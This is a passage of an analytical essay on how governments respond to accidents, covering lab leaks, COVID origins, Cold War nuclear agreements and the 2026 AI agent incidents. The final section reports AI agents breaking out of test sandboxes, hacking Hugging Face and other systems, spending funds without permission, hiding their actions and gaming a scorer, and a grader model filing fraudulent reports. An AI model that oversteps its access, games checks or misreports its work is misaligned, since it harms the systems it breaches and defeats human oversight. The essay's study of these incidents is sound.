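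The White House missed its own September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The order is evidence of reduced confidence at home because it reflects little trust in American oversight, but it reflects even less trust in China's. The United States feared accidents in China and responded by cutting China off, though it might instead have asked for inspections or prompt warnings.

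### The disputed origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Many of the first known patients had links to a market that sold live wild animals. The city also has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related coronaviruses from bats. Nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak, and nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, so the origin remains unresolved.

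Official bodies have reached different conclusions about the origin of Covid-19. A joint study by WHO and China in 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director general said the idea needed further investigation. By January 2025 the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the CIA favoured a research-related accident, the FBI with moderate confidence and the other two with low confidence. Four other American agencies and the National Intelligence Council had favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of an accident at 80 to 95 per cent in 2020.

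In June 2025 WHO's expert group on the origins of pathogens reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source for the Covid-19 virus. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied early patients' genetic sequences or details of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. China's government maintains that a leak is extremely unlikely and has suggested that the virus may have come from the United States.

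China's refusal to share records is suspicious, but it is only weak evidence of a leak, because a government might also refuse if it feared a hostile investigation or did not know what its own laboratories had done. The Soviet government hid its records on Sverdlovsk, and they became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The dispute has damaged the cooperation that an accident is supposed to encourage. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine. Many Australians saw this as punishment, although China gave other reasons. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second investigation because the plan included laboratory audits. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO, citing the organisation's handling of the pandemic, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

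Neither the Chinese nor the American government has had to draw a lesson about itself. Chinese officials deny that anything happened in their laboratories, and American officials who believe there was a leak mostly blame China, along with the American agencies that funded research there. A proven leak might have lowered confidence in high-containment laboratories in many countries at once.

### Whether states must report laboratory accidents

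In 1986, governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents, but no treaty contains a comparable general duty for laboratory accidents. Some laboratory accidents still fall under rules that states wrote for other purposes.

The most important are the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005, largely because of the natural SARS epidemic. The earlier version required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised version covers any event that may become an international emergency, whatever its origin. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria, namely that it is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government must always report even a single case of SARS, smallpox, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human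 influenza. It must also report the source of the danger where possible.

Under these rules Singapore, Taiwan's authorities (if the regulations bound them) and China would have had to report their SARS patients. They would have had to report the laboratory mistakes behind those cases only once they knew of them. The Soviet Union would have had to report the anthrax deaths, because they were serious and unusual. The United States would probably have had no duty to report the CDC's anthrax or influenza lapses, because nobody fell ill. As with the nuclear treaty, the government concerned first judges whether an event must be reported. WHO can ask it about rumours and expect a reply within 24 hours, but cannot send inspectors without its consent. Amendments that came into force in September 2025, which the United States rejected, created a new category of "pandemic emergency" but added no duty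 to report laboratory accidents.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without American participation. Under it, each party is to include laboratory safety in its national prevention plans, as far as its capacity allows, to prevent accidental infections and releases. The agreement does not require parties to report such accidents to anyone. Governments postponed an annex on sharing pathogen samples, which they had to settle before any country could sign, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

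The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 mainly to regulate trade in genetically modified crops, comes closer to the nuclear model. Its definition of living organisms includes viruses. A government must notify the countries at risk if an accident releases a modified organism that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm to biological diversity, taking human health into account. This could in principle cover an engineered virus, but not the natural strains that escaped in Sverdlovsk, Singapore and Beijing. The United States and Russia, which ran the two largest biological weapons programmes of the Cold War, have not joined. For most pathogens, then, a government has no binding duty to notify other countries until people may already be ill, and it need not disclose an escape that infects nobody.

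## Accident agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to report certain accidents with nuclear weapons to each other and to keep their warships from colliding, even though both guarded their nuclear weapons closely and were still building missiles aimed at each other. A rival may mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for the start of a war, so the country responsible has a reason to explain it.

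### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. Planners expected the test, code-named Castle Bravo, to release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it released 15 megatons. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the scientists had not realised how much the bomb's lithium fuel would add to the explosion. The blast threw much of the coral reef under the bomb into the air as radioactive dust.

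The Castle Bravo nuclear test was deliberate, but its size and the harm it did were unintended, so it counts as a domestic accident. Fallout landed on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The boat was 14 miles outside the American danger zone, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The US Navy had drawn that zone to keep spies away, not to protect health.

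American officials said little until the boat reached port two weeks later. The explanations they then considered did not require anyone to doubt the bomb's designers. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a change in the wind, though a government study in 2013 found that the explosion itself had dumped the fallout nearby. Other officials suspected foreign involvement. The embassy in Tokyo asked whether the fishermen had Communist relatives or listened to Communist radio stations, and the Japanese foreign ministry found no such links.

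The United States enlarged the danger zone tenfold and finished its series of tests that May. One of the fishermen died in September, and the United States paid Japan $2 million the following January. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United States' senior military officers, objected that their country was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking an agreement to stop.

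President Eisenhower was more sympathetic. He told his advisers in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was worried about the country's reputation, which is different from doubting whether its scientists could predict the next explosion.

### Nine years to the test ban

It took years to get from Bravo to a treaty, as Burr and Montford (2003) show in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world grew more afraid of fallout. In 1958 the three governments agreed to pause testing while they negotiated a permanent ban.

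The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Experts from both sides thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, but underground tests were easy to confuse with earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

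In October 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis made both more interested in a ban on nuclear tests, but they still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. President Kennedy would have considered five or six a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allows them underground. They signed it with Britain on 5 August.

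Historians differ on how much Bravo contributed to the test ban. The Nuclear Museum quotes Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the ban a direct response to concern about environmental damage from testing. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* treats the missile crisis as the turning point. The timing supports the second view, since fear of fallout had not stopped either side from resuming tests seven years after Bravo.

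The treaty bans the kinds of test that spread the most fallout, but those were also the tests that each side could detect without sending inspectors. The negotiators might have banned the same tests if nobody had worried about fallout, so the terms are not clear evidence of Bravo's influence. Kennedy also wanted a treaty as a way to stop more countries, above all China, from getting nuclear weapons.

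Bravo probably made fallout a political issue sooner. However, most of the fallout that people feared came from tests that had gone roughly as planned, so a government could support the ban without doubting its own competence. The ban also did not end the competition. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that testing continued, and underground tests became routine.

The missile crisis led more directly to the hotline agreement of June 1963, six weeks before the test ban. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit as backup. The United States used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The AI incident channel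 that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 loosely follows this precedent.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept up to 12 bombers with nuclear weapons in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Flying so many armed aircraft made accidents likely. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022). The public did not learn how close the bomb had come to exploding. Six months later the Air Force began the full-scale version of its programme of continuous flights.

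In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to end the nuclear-armed flights, but the military resisted and kept a smaller number.

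On 21 January 1968, fire broke out on a B-52 near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives again detonated and spread radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The bomber had been circling above Thule because the base's radar would give the first warning of a Soviet missile attack. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had a technical fault or had come under attack. But if the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost both the radar and the crew who could tell them what had happened. They could easily have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked, which was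 the mistake the flight was meant to prevent.

The Air Force took the nuclear weapons off its alert flights the next day, according to Hans Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, published by Nukestrat. It acted quickly partly because Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons there and was about to hold an election. The two governments took four months to negotiate a new agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. By 1968 missiles in silos and submarines had also made the flights less valuable, so the United States gave up less by stopping them than it would have in 1961. The programme had continued after the near-disaster at Goldsboro, which happened on American soil but was largely secret, until a less dangerous crash on an ally's territory, which nobody could hide, stopped it.

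Some Americans did lose confidence in their weapons. Carl Walske, who later played down Chernobyl for the American nuclear industry, was the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy in 1968 and had dealt in Denmark with the aftermath of the Thule accident. That year he set a standard under which a weapon in a crash or fire could have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Also in 1968, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, set up an independent group to assess the weapons' safety.

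### What the 1971 agreement requires

In 1969 the two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to limit long-range missiles and the defences against them. The published notes to Gerard Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1970) record that his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, proposed measures that April against accidental and unauthorised launches. Semenov also wanted measures against a "provocative attack", in which a third country would try to start a war between the superpowers.

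The Americans suspected that this last idea was aimed at China. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that notification should be easy to arrange, but that a Soviet draft seemed to suggest a form of alliance. The ambassador offered to drop any clause that caused trouble. In May 1970 Washington also had its delegation reword a statement so it would not imply joint systems for dealing with accidental launches, according to papers at the National Security Archive.

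What survived was short. The two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971, along with an agreement to improve the direct line. According to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side must:

- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and improve them "as it deems necessary";
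- notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, and this could create a risk of war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other.

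The two sides must mainly use the direct line for urgent messages. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions.

A government must report an accident only if it involves a possible detonation and a risk of war, and most weapons accidents don't meet the second condition. The crash at Palomares would probably not have qualified, since nobody was likely to mistake it for a Soviet attack. The crash at Thule was more likely to have qualified because of the radar there, but the United States could have argued that the danger had passed once the bombs had burned. Each government decides for itself whether an accident must be reported, as it does under the 1986 nuclear accident convention.

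The two countries' record of notifying each other since then is uneven. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter after the press had reported the false alarm. The agreement may not have covered the false alarm, because the computers had detected no real objects. In October 1986, an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic. Moscow informed Washington within about a day, much faster than it had told anyone about Chernobyl that spring.

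### The rules for warships

For years, American and Soviet ships and aircraft had shadowed one another at close range, made mock attacks and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, William Smith attributes this speed to the officers' practical approach and the lack of political attention.

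According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss complaints, so admirals could deal with a captain's dangerous manoeuvre before it reached national leaders.

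John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had an interest in praising an arrangement his navy helped to run. But relations between the two governments were very poor in the early 1980s, so a general thaw is unlikely to explain the decline. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* reports that eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union. This suggests that their navies found the model useful.

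The rules cannot stop a government that wants a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in coastal waters from which Moscow claimed the right to exclude them. In April 2016, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic.

### Why distrustful rivals could accept these duties

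The direct line and the agreements of 1971 and 1972 dealt with a few dangerous situations and did not limit either side's weapons. Neither country had to admit fault for a past accident or let in foreign inspectors. Each could also benefit without trusting the other's intentions, because even a hostile rival usually wants to avoid an accidental war.

The earlier calculation for notification treaties needs one change here, because a government that explains an accidental nuclear explosion may save itself as well as its neighbours. E is again the cost of admitting the accident. Let a be the chance that the rival will mistake the explosion for an attack, N the loss from the war that would follow, and r the share of that chance that a prompt message would remove. Reporting is worthwhile when

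a × N × r > E

Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for an attack and starting a war, the war would do 100,000 units of harm, and a message would halve the chance. Reporting the accident then prevents 500 units of expected harm, so a government should do it even if the embarrassment does 100 units of harm. At Chernobyl, the chance of such a war was practically zero, because nobody would have responded to a burning reactor with missiles. The same was true of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

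The value of r depends on whether the rival believes the message. A government that had launched a deliberate attack might also claim it was an accident in order to delay retaliation. A message is most useful when the rival can check it, for example by seeing on its own radar that no further missiles are coming.

### Humility or fear of being misread

Palomares and Thule may have taught both governments that they could not fully control their weapons. The State Department's account of the 1971 agreement partly supports this interpretation. It says that technical or human failure could cause a disaster "despite the most elaborate precautions", and the first duty in the agreement concerns each side's own safeguards. Another interpretation is that each side mainly feared the other would mistake an accident for an attack.

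The 1971 agreement fits a fear of misreading much better than it fits humility after Palomares and Thule. It covers false alarms, missile tests and interference with radar, all of which governments would want to hear about if they were afraid of misreading each other. Governments humbled by the two accidents would have had reason to exchange information about crashes, fires and lost bombs, or at least to set a common safety standard. The agreement does neither, and it lets each side decide what improvements it needs.

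Signing still requires a little humility, since a government that thought an accident impossible would see no need to plan how to explain one. But, as with the 1986 notification treaty, even an overconfident government would lose almost nothing by signing. The Soviet side's interest in guarding against provocation by a third country is another reason to doubt that it was mainly worried about its own accidents.

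American behaviour at home supports the same conclusion. When Sandia's engineers nicknamed their new safety devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974, three years after the agreement, Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official who wrote a history of the subject that the National Security Archive obtained, describes the official response as mostly delay. The Pentagon permanently banned one of the worst of these weapons, a short-range missile, from bombers on peacetime alert only in 1990, after the laboratories' directors had testified to Congress and the Washington Post had exposed the problem.

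## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 affected confidence at home

In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI models when they broke into another company's computers to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to. This was a domestic accident for the United States, and also a near miss because it did so little damage. Most research on near misses would lead us to expect a weak reaction. OpenAI did halt some of its training, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

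### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI gave the test to tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

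On 8 July, agents reached the internet and began leaving messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

An outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

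In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as determined to obtain the test's solutions. But METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check whether they had found each answer honestly. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

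METR's investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admitted they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

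Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and informed the police, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. An alarm went off on OpenAI's network on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July and publicly admitted its part a day later.

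The harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no tampering with the models the company offers to the public.

Some people at OpenAI had seen the problem earlier, but the organisation did not act on what they knew, as had happened at Davis-Besse in 1977. In late May one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on duty traced to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The leaders handling the repair had not grasped the importance of the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

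### Cases that came to light later

Companies found more incidents once they began looking. By the end of July, OpenAI was investigating further escapes from its tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cites Reuters. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, had found three cases of its models hacking outside companies. Anthropic blamed a mistake by Irregular, a contractor that helped run its tests, and a social network company blamed the same contractor for a similar lapse.

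OpenAI was less open about another case. On 4 September, outside researchers reported that its agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had kept quiet because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company then promised to publish rules for such disclosures.

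On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October, its public list had reached 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes one agent that got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, though Information Age reported that Australia's government did not hear of it until September.

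Most of the 19 cases disclosed over three months took place in May or June, and OpenAI found many of them only when it searched old records, so the number of disclosures does not necessarily mean the problem was getting worse. The cases are also not 19 independent pieces of evidence, since the same training methods may have caused several of them. The most recent case, from 6 October, is worrying because a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, weeks after the company had announced its repairs.

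### Carelessness, weak containment or uncontrollable systems

Officials who sound equally alarmed by these incidents may have drawn different conclusions. One is that OpenAI was careless and should be punished or made to follow better practice. Another is that the industry's containment is too weak and needs engineering work. The most serious is that people may be unable to control such systems reliably, however careful they are.

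Only the last conclusion gives a confident government much reason to seek an agreement. In the earlier treaty example, signing paid off once the government put the risk of disaster at 4 per cent. Suppose it thinks the risk is 1 per cent if the problem is carelessness or weak containment, because engineers can fix both, and 10 per cent if nobody can reliably control the systems. If it gives that last possibility a weight of w, its overall estimate in per cent is

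1 × (1 − w) + 10 × w

This reaches 4 when w is one third. A government that gives it less weight can fine the company, pay for better containment and still have no reason to sign.

There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on this test. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, as saying that sandboxes, the isolated environments used for such tests, are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear operators often physically disconnect their systems from the internet, which OpenAI had not done.

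There is also a strong case that containment was weak, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product made models more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the test. That result is encouraging, but it comes from an evaluation OpenAI designed after the accident. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before and that nobody could patch every hole "a creative AI" might find.

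The evidence that such systems may be uncontrollable is more mixed. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. METR found that agents had disguised some of what they were doing in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI's review found that complex cheating had become more common during training, which had rewarded it. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and some refused to take part. OpenAI's staff shut the tests down quickly once they understood what was happening.

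Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The July evidence makes this forecast about stronger models more believable, but it proves only that OpenAI's containment failed and that its staff missed the signs.

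People can reasonably disagree about whether this incident was a loss of control. The agents ran outside their limits for 11 days, but mostly because nobody realised. Booth reported that observers considered it the first real case of loss of control, while OpenAI said more cautiously that its models now made such incidents possible.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's explanation of the incident became more self-critical over about five weeks. On 21 July it said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with the models' abilities. On 26 August it called the incident a "warning shot", said it should never have happened, and acknowledged faults in training, monitoring and the handling of early warnings. Investigators of Three Mile Island similarly traced the operators' mistakes to the system around them, but in this case OpenAI identified the wider causes itself.

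It also now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. It quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying it was "a good time to slow down", which he attributed to misbehaviour by unreleased models. At the beginning of October, the company cancelled the launch of an updated Astra after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Holding back a product puts a firm at a commercial disadvantage, so these delays are better evidence of lower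 confidence than a new procedure would be.

Other decisions point the opposite way. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. Reassigning the work does not necessarily mean doing less of it, but the timing was odd because the company had just received a warning.

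David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the company had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach had become too risky. He wanted AI companies to adopt layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

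On 22 October METR, an outside organisation, reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found new weaknesses. Two days earlier it had reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misbehaviour. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. If so, this reason for confidence will weaken as models become more capable.

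On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so although it shows caution at Anthropic, we can't simply credit it to the summer's accidents. The delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

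Employees seem to have lost more confidence than their companies have admitted losing. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their doubts come closest to the conclusion that nobody can reliably control such systems, but Axios did not establish how many employees hold each view. The companies have mostly responded as if the problem were weak containment and faulty training. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* similarly found that both had largely blamed small operational mistakes and impossible tasks.

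### President Trump's changing tone

The federal government's position is harder to read. On 14 September, almost two months after OpenAI's admission, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

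Trump's tone clearly softened between September and early November. But he did not admit in any of these remarks that American companies control their models less well than he had thought. Officials made a similar admission about nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A government can set up a task force because it fears its own systems, or because it fears a rival's and wants to stay ahead. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the second motive at least as well as the first. Warnings from AI researchers, Trump's talks with China and other news may also have influenced him, so the effect of the July incident itself is uncertain.

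### Laws that did not require a report

OpenAI disclosed the July incident voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. But according to Booth, these requirements cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

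Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. He was glad OpenAI had disclosed what he called a crime, but thought "the law shouldn't give them a choice."

A bill in Congress has a similar gap. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would also require them to report certain events, including a loss of control, but only if they occur outside "structured testing".

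| Law or bill | When a company must report | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No duty |
| RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it | Lower threshold | Duty, according to Bores |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control and a few other events, outside structured testing | No duty, because it began in a test |

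Such thresholds have the same weakness as the 1986 nuclear treaty, which would not have required a report on Davis-Besse. They let companies keep quiet about the near misses that would be most useful to regulators. Exempting tests is understandable, since developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and might otherwise have to report it every time they succeed. But the exemption makes little sense once a model has left the test and entered somebody else's computers.

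The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its sponsors' concern cannot have come from the accident. They already had a solution and used the accident to promote it, much as critics of risky virus research did after the American laboratory lapses of 2014.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, according to the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none had become law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. A politician who thought OpenAI had merely been careless would have little reason to want such limits, so the draft suggests that a few legislators have deeper doubts.

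California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A plaintiff almost has to blame carelessness, because a court can hold a company responsible but cannot rule that a technology is beyond anyone's control. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their models better, but Californians may also conclude that the state has dealt with the problem.

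### How the public reacted

To measure the effect on public opinion, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after July, as CBS News did about nuclear plants in 1977 and 1979. A single poll from the autumn can show how worried people are, but not whether they have become more worried since July.

Votes are an even rougher guide to public confidence. On 3 November Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and almost everywhere they sided against the industry. But opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results don't show that the Hugging Face incident reduced trust in AI companies.

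Commentators disagreed about how to take the news. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's admission was publicity first and an apology second. Announcing that a company's models can break into a well-defended business also advertises their power. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took the attack seriously enough to ask OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

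### China's response to an American accident

The July break-in was a foreign accident for China, and state media explained it much as the Soviet press had explained Three Mile Island. On 23 July the state-run Global Times published *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), which quotes a Chinese technology analyst who said the incident had exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI.

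The article had a fair point. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. But the company said this was not an argument against safety measures. A model without such filters would also help an attacker. The Global Times also quoted a researcher who called for the two countries to cooperate on AI risks, so its criticism of the American system did not rule out cooperation.

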